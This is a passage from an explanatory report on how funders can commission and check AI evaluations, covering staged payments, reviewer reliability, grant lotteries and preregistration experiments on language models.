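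The network also wants evaluators to tune their prompts on different tasks from the ones they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. On a small benchmark, that split can leave a funder with an imprecise result. Out of 40 software tasks, only eight to 12 would count towards the final score, and the margin of error for an agent that solves half the tasks would grow from about 15 points with all 40 scored to between 28 and 35. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. A small benchmark would do better to set aside about five tasks for tuning and score the rest.

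A larger limitation is that the network wrote for evaluators who use existing tests and did not explain how to build new ones. It also did not cover agents in detail, although much of its advice applies to them. Instead, it referred readers to the NIST draft, METR's example protocol and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, who had audited agent benchmarks. UK AISI has said that network members will focus particularly on agents in their next round of guidance. Until then, a funder paying for new agent tasks will probably find Zhu and colleagues' checklist more useful than the network's document.

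For the final report, a funder could start with the minimum list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The list covers the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. ISED also advises evaluators to hold back dangerous content and part of the test set. It notes that companies can train on imitations of published questions, so a team has to withhold a large share of its tasks to reduce contamination substantially. The share needed is still in dispute, so a grant agreement that requires "a private test set" should specify what percentage of tasks to withhold.

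Researchers have also tried to agree on minimum practices. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reported that a group called Evals-Consensus had published guidance on building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. The guidance followed a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between them. Organisations and individuals in several countries signed a statement of support. The systematic review in the appendix of *Evaluation Cards* (2026) informed a Delphi study of evaluation standards, probably the same one. Two reviewers took part in every step of the review, but it still relied on subjective judgement and may have given too much weight to highly cited work. Consensus is useful to a funder mainly because applicants are less likely to dispute the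 terms, but it is not evidence that a practice makes scores more accurate.

For the code, a funder could require an entry in the register of Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations built with Inspect. Since May 2026, developers have kept the code in their own repository and added a pointer to one exact version of it, according to Inspect Evals' *Prepare Eval For Submission*. An automatic check validates the entry and a reviewer approves it. A programme officer can confirm in a few minutes that the entry exists. The entry lets outsiders find a fixed version of the test, but the pointer is useless if the team deletes its repository, so the funder should keep a copy.

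Funders can also ask for results in a common format. *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, from IBM Research, describes a file that records who produced a result, which model they tested, the settings and how to interpret the score, with room for the model's answer to each prompt. Producing this file adds very little work if the team knows about it from the start, and it makes the results much easier to compare with other people's.

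### A payment schedule for the 40 tasks

The funder could pay the software team's $400,000 in four parts, one at the start of each stage so that nobody has to work unpaid. Each payment after the first would depend on a check of the previous stage's work.

| Payment | What it covers | Check before the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Three tasks | A reviewer runs two models on them and reads the records |
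| $100,000 | Ten more tasks | Outside engineers complete tasks that the funder picks at random; an empty answer and a wrong one both fail |
| $200,000 | The remaining 27 tasks | The same checks on a new sample, and a deposited plan for the main run |
| $70,000 | The main run, the report and a year of repairs | None |

The early checks matter most because the funder would have spent only $30,000 at the first, compared with $130,000 at the second and $330,000 at the third. If a task takes an engineer four days, one outside attempt at $100 an hour costs $3,200. Five attempts cost $16,000, or 4% of the grant, which is cheap compared with finding out after publication that the tasks are broken.

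None of the payments depends on the scores. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, includes the condition that outside evaluators working inside AI companies accept no payment that depends on what they find. A funder can break this rule by accident if it pays only for tasks that current models fail, because the team then profits from unclear instructions and missing files, which also make models fail. A safer condition for payment is that a skilled person completes the task. The funder can prefer hard tasks when it reviews the design, and then pay for any sound task built to that design, even if a new model solves it.

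The agreement needs a separate rule for the year of repairs. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, concludes that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire them. The rule could, for instance, require the team to publish a corrected version within 60 days if users show that more than two of the 40 tasks are faulty.

### Code that runs and tests that measure

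A team could meet every required item in the British standard with 40 tasks that ask an agent to rename files. The code would run, the unit tests would pass, and a log would show that a model had completed a sample, but nobody would learn whether agents can do an engineer's work. Some general advice for developers also has no bearing on validity. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, for example, includes rules on how to name constants and import code, which help the next programmer.

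This was less of a problem for the British bounty than it looks, because a specialist had already reviewed the design and the standard was only needed to confirm that the developer had built what the specialist approved. A funder that uses such a standard without a design review lacks that protection, but it can move some of the recommended items into the required list. Expert advice is easy to require, since the team can submit the expert's name and notes on how to do the task. Attempts by people outside the team show whether the instructions make sense to someone who did not write them.

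A longer list also has drawbacks. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. Once payment depends on a checklist, teams will satisfy its wording with as little work as they can. Random checks are harder to game than documents, because a team that doesn't know which tasks the reviewer will pick has to make all of them work.

The funder cannot judge predictive validity at any payment stage, because the evidence for it comes only after the tasks are finished. The funder could pay a different team a fixed fee, whatever the result, to collect that evidence, but it cannot reasonably delay paying the benchmark's authors until the results are in.

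### Who can afford to start unpaid

A design for the British bounty might take several evenings, and the build could take two weeks of full-time work before any payment except the £2,000 for computing. Someone with a salary from a university or technology company can take that risk. A student with rent to pay or a researcher in a poorer country may not be able to, though £3,000 would be worth more in a poorer country. METR warned that, even if they succeeded, it might be unable to pay people in countries under American sanctions or people in the United States on visas that do not allow paid work. It urged anyone concerned to get in touch before starting.

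Funders can fix much of this by paying for early-stage work even when it fails. The British institute could have offered every applicant who passed the design review a fixed £3,000 for a first task, accepted or not. Ten developers would have cost £30,000, about the same as two tasks at the top of the institute's pay range. Some would have taken the money and delivered little, but the design review would have limited their number. METR's $200 payment for a specification is a smaller version of this idea, although METR paid only for specifications it liked. Another METR bounty, for examples of very difficult software bugs, offered $60 an hour or $200, whichever was greater, for putting the code into METR's format, but nothing for submissions that missed the requirements.

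Unpaid application processes are easier to defend when they are short, because the unfairness grows with the hours. Coefficient Giving also pays nothing for the roughly seven hours its forms take. A funder that wants a working sample should pay for it.

### Research that has no pass mark

A funder can pass or fail a task against a written standard, but it has no equivalent test for a study of whether extra elicitation raises scores. A careful team may find no difference, and a funder that withheld money for that answer would be paying for positive results. Some of the work also can't be specified in advance, because what the team does in its second year depends on what it learned in the first.

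Funders can still set conditions on how the team carries out the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a checklist for experiments that give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people without it. Before the study, researchers decide what to randomize (such as individual people or whole classes), how to keep the comparison group from using AI, and what evidence would support their claim. A funder could release the money for recruiting participants once the team has made these decisions. It could then check whether the team's final claim specifies the people studied, the kind of access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. If the team cannot state its conclusion this way, it has probably claimed too much. For studies without human participants, funders can use the early phases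 of the procedure by Carro and colleagues in the same way.

Schmidt Sciences takes a looser approach and judges progress once a year, which is probably better than a pass mark for open-ended research. The weakness is that the team seeking renewal writes the annual report. A funder could reduce this problem by choosing one analysis before each renewal and asking an outside researcher to rerun it from the team's saved records. Teams that expect this check have a good reason to keep their records in order from the start.

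## Can reviewers tell in advance which projects will hold up?

A funder that chooses projects by their design or team assumes that experts can tell from a proposal which ones will produce a sound evaluation. If experts can do this well, the funder should spend weeks choosing among applicants; otherwise, it would do better to reject the obviously bad proposals and spread its money over many of the rest.

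A direct test would compare the ratings a funder gave to AI evaluation proposals with the faults that outside engineers later found in the finished evaluations. Nobody seems to have published such a study, though Open Philanthropy's unpublished predictions about its grants could provide data for one. The evidence therefore comes from other fields, mostly medicine and social science, where funders and researchers have recorded scores for longer.

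### Whether reviewers agree with each other

Reviewers who contradict each other about a proposal can't all be right, so their level of agreement limits how well their ratings can predict anything. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the American government. They collected scores and written comments from 43 reviewers on 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer assigned than on the research proposed.

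A member of the team also explained in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that each reviewer was internally consistent, but that reviewers had no common way to convert a number of weaknesses into a score. Two people reading the plan for 40 software tasks might both notice that nobody has tried the instructions and that the private test set is small. One might give the proposal a good score because both faults are easy to fix, while the other might reject it.

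When NIH reviewers discuss applications in a panel, they come to agree with each other but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. Because a second panel would probably have reached a different answer, agreement within one panel can mislead a funder into thinking the answer is right.

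The largest study of the subject is newer and less bleak. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in the Registered Report *Why do reviewers disagree?*. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single review it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. For the average of the three to five reviews each application typically received, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Researchers conventionally call 0.75 good.

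Adding reviewers helps, but slowly. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores (*r*) is 0.2, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.43, and it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that the four funders they studied would need between eight and 14 reviewers for each application. A funder of AI research would struggle to find that many qualified reviewers with no ties to the applicant.

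Better reviewers may not solve the problem either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected outside specialists to agree more than ordinary panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they saw more methodological questions on which informed people differ. Adjusting every score for its reviewer's general severity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so most of it came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works. They expect modest gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms. An AI funder could, for example, ask reviewers whether anyone outside the team will attempt the tasks, instead of asking them to score rigour out of ten.

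Reliability can be low even when reviewers are careful. The Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the smallest disagreements between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because its scores fell in a narrow band. If all the applicants are about equally good, reviewers cannot rank them reliably, and it matters less which of them win.

In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found generally very high agreement among experts judging applications to a European Union research programme, both in their independent assessments and after they had met. Each proposal usually had three experts. The researchers suggested that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain the agreement, and warned that differences in procedure and statistics make comparisons with other studies difficult. An AI funder therefore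 can't assume that its reviewers are as unreliable as the NIH's, but it can find out cheaply by sending ten proposals to two separate groups and comparing the rankings.

### Whether good scores lead to good results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so a funder also needs to know whether their scores predict how projects turn out. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) examined 102,740 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Review panels had ranked all of them in the top 20% of applications, roughly the range the NIH funds. For each grant, the researchers counted the papers published within five years that acknowledged it, and the citations those papers had received by the end of 2013.

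The panels' scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants in the top two percentiles earned more citations than the rest, but below that the scores were nearly useless for telling grants apart. Among the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

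Fang and colleagues took their data from an earlier analysis of more than 130,000 grants, which had reached a more favourable conclusion. The earlier analysis included many grants with much worse scores than those Fang and colleagues studied. It found that a grant scoring about ten percentile points worse received about 15% fewer citations, even after allowing for the applicant's publication record and institution.

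The two results are compatible. Reviewers may be able to tell excellent proposals from mediocre ones but not from very good ones. The NIH's budget forces its panels to attempt the harder distinction, and reviewers for popular AI calls have to attempt it too. In a round as crowded as the AI Safety Fund's, the last few places probably went to applicants who were hard to distinguish from those who just missed out. Neither analysis can show how the rejected projects would have done, because both covered only funded projects.

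Both analyses also counted papers and citations, which measure how much attention research gets, not whether it is correct. SWE-bench Verified has plenty of citations despite its many flawed tests. Researchers cite a benchmark because their rivals report scores on it, and sometimes to criticise it. A reviewer who is good at spotting bad scoring scripts might look useless in a study that counts citations. The NIH results are good evidence that reviewers struggle to predict influence, but much weaker evidence about whether they can predict errors.

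A Dutch experiment raises the question of whether reviewers use the proposal at all. The Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*, a programme of talks, describes a Dutch Research Council competition for early-career awards of €800,000. A random half of the panelists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the proposals had no detectable effect on the rankings.

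The panelists may have judged mainly the person, or they may have learned enough from one paragraph. The experiment compared rankings and not later results, so it can't show which group chose better. It still gives funders that ask for a long validity argument reason to doubt that reviewers weigh it. A funder with a two-step application could test this at almost no cost by having reviewers score the short form before the full proposal and counting how many decisions change. Funders could also hide the CV, as the Villum Foundation in Denmark does in its Villum Experiment programme, where reviewers see only an anonymous proposal.

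### Forecasting which findings replicate

Studies of replication come closer to measuring soundness. In the largest, SCORE, 865 researchers examined published work in the social and behavioural sciences, funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that teams repeated studies from 164 papers with new data, and 49% of the papers replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. On average, the new effects were less than half the size of the original ones.

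SCORE also asked people to predict these outcomes for 3,000 papers, using two methods that Mody and colleagues describe in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets linked to whether a finding would replicate, and the organisers read the market price as a forecast. In the repliCATS project, groups of people discussed each paper under a fixed procedure. On the best-performing of several metrics for each method, the two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time, though the other metrics would look less impressive. Someone who predicted failure for every paper would have been right about half the time, so the forecasters had some skill.

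Experience may matter less than a good procedure. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced participants at judging early COVID-19 research. Both groups used a structured process and did better than chance, and the difference in accuracy between them was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for AI funders, who could give careful reviewers from software testing or statistics a good set of questions instead of relying on the few famous people in the field.

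The main reason for caution is that these forecasters read finished papers, so they could see how many people took part, how large the effect was and how narrowly it passed a statistical test. A reviewer of a grant proposal has none of this, so 76% is probably close to the best a funder could expect from its reviewers, who may do much worse. A proposal that includes three working tasks and records of what agents did on them narrows the gap by giving reviewers some finished work to judge.

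A funder would also have to decide what counts as holding up. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to the SCORE replications, and between 28.6% and 74.8% of claims passed, depending on the measure. In *Evaluation of replication success* (2026), van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás tested these measures with simulated data and concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a definite verdict.

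Benchmarks have an advantage here, because an engineer can check a single task and tell whether its scoring is wrong. But the funder has to choose a standard in advance, such as outsiders finding serious faults in at most two of the 40 software tasks. It should also keep that standard separate from other signs of quality, such as tidy code, because SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

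### Language models as proposal reviewers

Funders have started to try language models as reviewers, but the published trials do not show whether the models can predict which projects will produce good research. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that compared pairs of proposals more than a thousand times and ranked them with the method used for chess players. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it was as good as human generalists at identifying the proposals the funder had eventually paid for. That test measured only agreement with the funder's past choices, which may have been poor. The system handled the current year's pool in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. RoRI's *AI in Funding* describes British government projects to test AI for rejecting applications early, reviewing them and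 reviewing the reviews, but gives no results. At the Austrian Science Fund, Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, used GPT-4 only to analyse 140 reports by human reviewers. The most relevant evidence comes from SCORE, where none of the three automated methods predicted replication consistently well. Andrew Tyner, who led the replication paper, told The New York Times (2026) that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive". For now, a funder could sensibly use a model to check whether a proposal includes a budget for human testers, and leave the ranking to people.

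### What a weak screen is worth

Reviewers can be worth paying even if they are often wrong. In a hypothetical call, 100 teams apply and 40 of them would produce a sound benchmark. Reviewers pass 70% of the sound proposals and 40% of the unsound ones, which leaves 28 sound proposals and 24 unsound ones. If the funder picks from those 52 at random, about 54% of its projects will be sound, compared with 40% without review. The figures in the table are also invented.

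| Proposals that would yield a sound benchmark | Sound ones that reviewers pass | Unsound ones that reviewers pass | Sound share of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| 20% | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 72% |

Reviewers help the funder more by catching bad proposals than by recognising good ones. Cutting the share of unsound proposals that pass review from 40% to 20% raises the share of approved proposals that are sound from 54% to 70%. Raising the share of sound proposals that pass from 70% to 90% increases it only to 60%. A funder with far more applicants than it can fund can tolerate losing some good ones, so it should ask reviewers to look for fatal flaws.

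The quality of the applicants matters at least as much as the skill of the reviewers. With the same reviewers, the share of funded projects that are sound is 30% if few applicants are capable and 72% if most are. A clear call for proposals that discourages weak applicants, or a small payment that helps strong ones prepare, could therefore do as much good as a second review panel.

It is less certain that reviewers are good at finding flaws. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81% to 82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the top-scoring ones. Chance could produce much of this gap. If two reviewers each rejected 80% of applications at random, the second would reject 80% of the applications the first rejected, but fund only 20% of those the first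 funded. The paper also found that reviewers' scores differed more on the poorer applications. Fang and colleagues nevertheless describe general agreement that peer review can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones. This seems plausible in AI evaluation, since a reviewer can point to a specific flaw, such as a scoring rule that rewards an empty answer.

Whether the review is worth its cost depends mostly on the size of the grants. If four reviewers each spend five hours on each of the 100 proposals at $100 an hour, the review costs $200,000. If the funder makes 20 grants of $400,000, the review adds 2.5% to its costs and raises the expected number of sound benchmarks from eight to about 11. Getting three more by funding additional proposals at random would cost about $3 million. If the 20 grants were $10,000 each, the review would cost as much as the grants.

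### The case for spreading the money

Sceptics argue that when reviewers cannot tell which proposals are best, their choices are biased, perhaps towards a famous name, a familiar idea or confident writing, and the funder then mistakes these preferences for quality. Averaging the scores can also favour safe work. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings, so funders that rank by the average are less likely to pay for them. For example, a new kind of test for AI deception might delight one reviewer and baffle two others, and lose to a larger version of an existing test that all three found acceptable.

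A lottery avoids this false precision. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of applications and let the agency choose among them at random or according to its priorities. They noted that the New Zealand Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

In 2023 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of random selection for its Small Research Grants of £10,000. According to RoRI, reviewers decide only whether an application is good enough, and the academy draws the winners at random from those that pass. By February 2025, more than 2,000 applications had entered the draw. The academy had seen an increase in applicants who were not white and a wider geographic spread, and had extended the method to a second scheme.

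These results show who takes part, but not whether the lottery funds better research, because the academy was still monitoring more detailed outcomes. The trial also involved small grants, where careful ranking is hardest to justify. At £10,000, a bad choice wastes little money, and the researcher's time may matter more. In a lottery for $400,000 grants, the funder would risk much more on each draw.

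The case for spreading money is stronger when the funder checks the first tasks before paying for the rest. If that check catches three of every four weak teams and rejects no strong ones, as in the earlier staged-payment example, it separates weak teams from strong ones better than the reviewers do. The next table shows four ways to end up with 20 full projects from the same invented pool of applicants. A first grant costs $40,000, the rest of the project costs $360,000, and a review of all 100 proposals costs $200,000.

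| Method | Total cost | Sound benchmarks out of 20 | Cost of each sound benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $8.0 million | 8 | $1.0 million |
| Review, then lottery | $8.2 million | About 11 | About $760,000 |
| Lottery, small first grants, then a check of the tasks | About $8.7 million | About 15 | About $600,000 |
| Review, lottery, small first grants, then a check | About $8.6 million | About 16 | About $520,000 |

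In this example, small first grants do better than review, and the two together do best. With review, the funder would need about 31 first grants to find 20 teams that pass, compared with about 36 without it. The advantage of first grants would shrink if early tasks were a poor guide to later ones, for example if a team put its best people on the first three tasks and gave the other 37 to students. If the check caught only one weak team in four, the lottery with small first grants would produce about nine sound benchmarks, fewer than review alone.

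Hits-based giving, an approach that Open Philanthropy has advocated, accepts even more failure. The funder expects many grants to achieve little, because a few very large successes can justify the whole portfolio, much as venture capitalists do with start-ups. For example, if LAB-Bench and Cybench were the only useful results of the $25 million from the 2023 call for benchmarks, which nobody has claimed, each would have cost about $12.5 million. A funder who thinks that governments need such tests before they can judge new models might still consider that a good price.

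A funder with this outlook should not rank proposals by average score, because an unlikely project with an enormous payoff will usually come out in the middle. The Federation of American Scientists tried an alternative, which RoRI also describes. Its reviewers forecast each project's probability of success and rated its scientific and social impact separately. They found the process easy to use, though the organisers still needed to define project milestones more clearly and improve how reviewers scored impact. The funder can multiply the probability by the impact and deliberately fund an unlikely project instead of rejecting it for its middling scores. It can also check the forecasts later, which it can't do with a rating of "very good".

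### When a failed project does harm

When funders apply hits-based giving to safety tests, its weak point is the assumption that a failed project wastes only the money spent on it. Unlike a failed medical study, which usually produces a paper that few people read, a failed safety test can produce a wrongly reassuring score. If the British government testers had missed the faulty tool in their agent, the people who decide on a model's release might have believed a score that was too low. A flawed test is worse if governments adopt it than if everybody ignores it, so a project that counts as a large success because of its adoption can also be a large failure.

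The best method for a funder depends on how much harm a misleading benchmark does. Suppose users notice two thirds of the unsound benchmarks before relying on them, and the remaining third mislead somebody. Under the plain lottery, 20 grants then produce eight sound benchmarks and four misleading ones, so the grants do more good than harm only if a misleading benchmark does less than twice as much harm as a sound one does good. The limit rises to about 3.5 times with review, and to 14 times with review, small first grants and a check. The last figure is probably too high, because users are also least likely to notice the faults that survive a check.

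Nobody knows the real ratio, and it must vary with the test. A misleading benchmark of office work might cost a company some money, while a misleading test of biological weapons skills could contribute to a disaster. So a funder can reasonably use a lottery for studies of prompting methods and choose much more carefully when paying for tests that governments will use to clear models for release.

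Sceptics can reasonably reply that a funder can take risks when it awards a grant and still be strict about how people use the result. Until outsiders have checked a new benchmark, the funder could ask teams to label it as experimental and advise governments and companies not to base decisions on it. The label only works if users respect it, and an AI company that scores well on an experimental test has a strong incentive to publish the score anyway. An experimental test is also often the only one available for a new danger, so a government may use it despite the label.

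A funder could learn how well its reviewers predict which projects will hold up if it awarded a few grants by lottery. Before making the awards, it would record each reviewer's forecasts, such as the chance that outsiders will find serious faults in no more than two of 40 tasks. It would then draw a few winners at random from the proposals that narrowly missed, and have outside engineers check the finished tests without knowing which projects the reviewers preferred. The funder would see how some projects it would otherwise have rejected turned out, which the NIH studies don't show.

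A single funder would need a long time to gather enough finished projects to test its forecasts. With 20 projects, the correlation between forecasts and results would have to be above about 0.44 to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The funder would need nearly 800 projects to have a good chance of detecting a link as weak as the one Fang and colleagues found. If several funders used the same forecast question and the same check, they could pool their results, and 100 projects would be enough to rule out chance for a correlation of about 0.2.

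## Does preregistration make evaluation results more reliable?

Reviewers are poor at predicting which projects will hold up, so a funder depends partly on the conditions it attaches to a grant. A registered plan is one of the cheapest conditions, and it clearly makes a report easier to check. Researchers have only begun to test whether it also makes AI evaluation results more likely to be correct.

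### The next-model experiment

Thomas and colleagues ran the most direct test, using two tasks in which there was no effect to find. One was the comparison of food diaries, where the later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. In the other, models labelled 100 peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to capable chatbots, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero. A researcher looking for headlines would want the models to label a high share as AI-written.

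The researchers ran both tasks in 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 14 released before they registered their plan and six after. Some configurations pushed the model towards the desired answer, for example by suggesting that polished, generic wording might be a sign of AI. Others only changed the randomness settings or put ten items into one request. The researchers counted a configuration as producing a false effect if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the later day in at least 53% of its answers.

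For each false effect, the researchers checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model to be released. The share of false effects that disappeared, called the mitigation rate, was 73.9% for the reviews (17 of 23) and 72.7% for the diaries (32 of 44). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 88% for the reviews and from 58% to 84% for the diaries.

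These rates need a comparison before we can call them impressive. The published results also include how often any configuration produced a false effect on any model.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% AI-written | Later day lower in 50% of pairs |
| What counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False effects among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
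| False effects that came back on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the diary task, a configuration that had misled one model misled the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all configurations. Most of those false effects were probably luck, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. Any new set of answers would have removed most of them, but rerunning the same model might not have produced new answers, because a model with its randomness turned down tends to repeat itself.

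For the reviews, by contrast, a configuration that had produced a false effect on one model was about twice as likely as average to produce one on the next, so some configurations had a lasting bias. Putting ten reviews into one plainly worded request produced a false effect on three consecutive releases: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which called 13% of the reviews AI-written. A researcher who had registered that configuration in the two weeks before Sonnet 4.6 came out would have followed the procedure perfectly and still published a false result.

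In the forward-looking part of the study, the last model before registration was GPT 5.4. Seven configurations had produced false effects on it, one with the reviews and six with the diaries. Only one of them, a diary configuration with increased randomness, also did so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after registration. GPT 5.4 was so new that it was missing from the registered list of pilot models, a departure the researchers disclose in a footnote. The departure didn't make their result look stronger, since none of the five configurations that had produced false effects on the previous release, GPT 5.3, did so on Grok 4.20.

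Grok 4.20 still produced false effects, in three configurations with the diaries and two with the reviews. Most of these configurations had not produced false effects with GPT 5.4. A researcher who waited for the new model and then searched through configurations could have found a false effect to publish. Four of the six models released after registration had at least one configuration that produced one. This is the study's best evidence for committing to a plan, since using a newer model without one would have given much less protection.

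### Stress tests and limits

Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who tries to beat the procedure by registering whichever configuration had the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had misled the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or higher. It was at least 50% for each company's models analyzed separately, though some of those figures rest on very few cases.

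They also tested the procedure on real effects, because one that made every effect disappear would score perfectly and be useless. They resampled the diary pairs so that the later day had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of them. An effect detected on one model reappeared on the next model about as often as it did when the same model judged a new sample of pairs.

The study's main weakness is its low bar for a false effect, 53%. With 100 diary pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant in the usual one-sided test. Only two of the 184 usable diary results did, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither configuration reached 59% on the next model. The researchers registered the lower bar in advance and chose it so that they could detect shifts of about three points in a small sample. As a result, though, the diary task mostly shows small tilts that appear and disappear, and provides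 little evidence about the false findings that a journal might print. Another limitation is that both tasks had only two possible answers.

### What carries over to tests of the models themselves

The models in these tasks were instruments for measuring what was in the diaries and reviews, whereas the agent in the 40 software tasks is itself being measured, so different lessons apply.

The AI grader is the closest match. If the software team uses a model to judge whether each repair is readable, the team could reword the grader's instructions until its favourite agent came out ahead, just as the diet researcher could. The team could instead register the instructions, save the agents' work, and use the first eligible model released afterwards as the grader. This would cost little because nobody would have to run the agents again.

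The case for fixing a configuration in advance is weaker for elicitation. Testers who want to know whether a model can break into a server should search for the configuration that works best, because an attacker would. If one prompt in 11 gets the agent in, the ability is real, even if the next model needs a different prompt. The winning prompt may still have been lucky, so a better safeguard is to register how many prompts the team will try and to score the winner only on tasks that weren't used in the search.

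The experiment did not include agents, so it can't show how often the harness that performs best with one model also performs best with the next. A harness that gives an agent a working file editor probably helps most models, while a peculiar phrase in a prompt may help only one.

### Registered Reports in psychology

Other fields have used preregistration for much longer. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist, with 152 randomly chosen ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. In another count, cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 60% of Registered Reports had null results, five times the rate in regular articles.

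A lower share of positive results could mean that fewer of them are false. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, 30 of which are true, and each planned test detects a true effect 80% of the time. If they stick to their plans, they will report about 28 positive results, of which 13% are false. If they instead try 11 independent analyses of each idea and report a positive result if any of them works, they will report about 60, of which half are false.

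But the share of positive results could also fall because researchers had started to test less likely ideas, which would make the remaining positive results less trustworthy. Registered Reports also differ from ordinary papers in ways besides having a plan. The journal's promise to publish means that negative results that might otherwise go unpublished appear, and reviewers can fix the design. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, later changes to the plan must also be minor and need the editor's approval. Researchers who choose the format may be more careful to begin with.

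There is some evidence that the studies are better too. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics. The Registered Reports scored much higher for rigour and overall quality, and about the same for novelty. These ratings are researchers' opinions, and nobody reran the studies for the comparison.

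*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) offers a cleaner comparison by leaving out Registered Reports. It matched 193 psychology studies that had an ordinary preregistration with 193 similar studies that had none. The researchers expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed. Two earlier comparisons that included Registered Reports had found fewer positive results among preregistered studies, 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other.

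This suggests that much of the improvement comes from outside review and the promise to publish, and less from depositing a plan. The evidence is not conclusive, because the preregistered studies had all earned a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistering, and the sample could not include registered studies that failed and were never published. Still, it gives funders a good reason to have somebody review the plan instead of only requiring researchers to deposit one.

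### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials were registered on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

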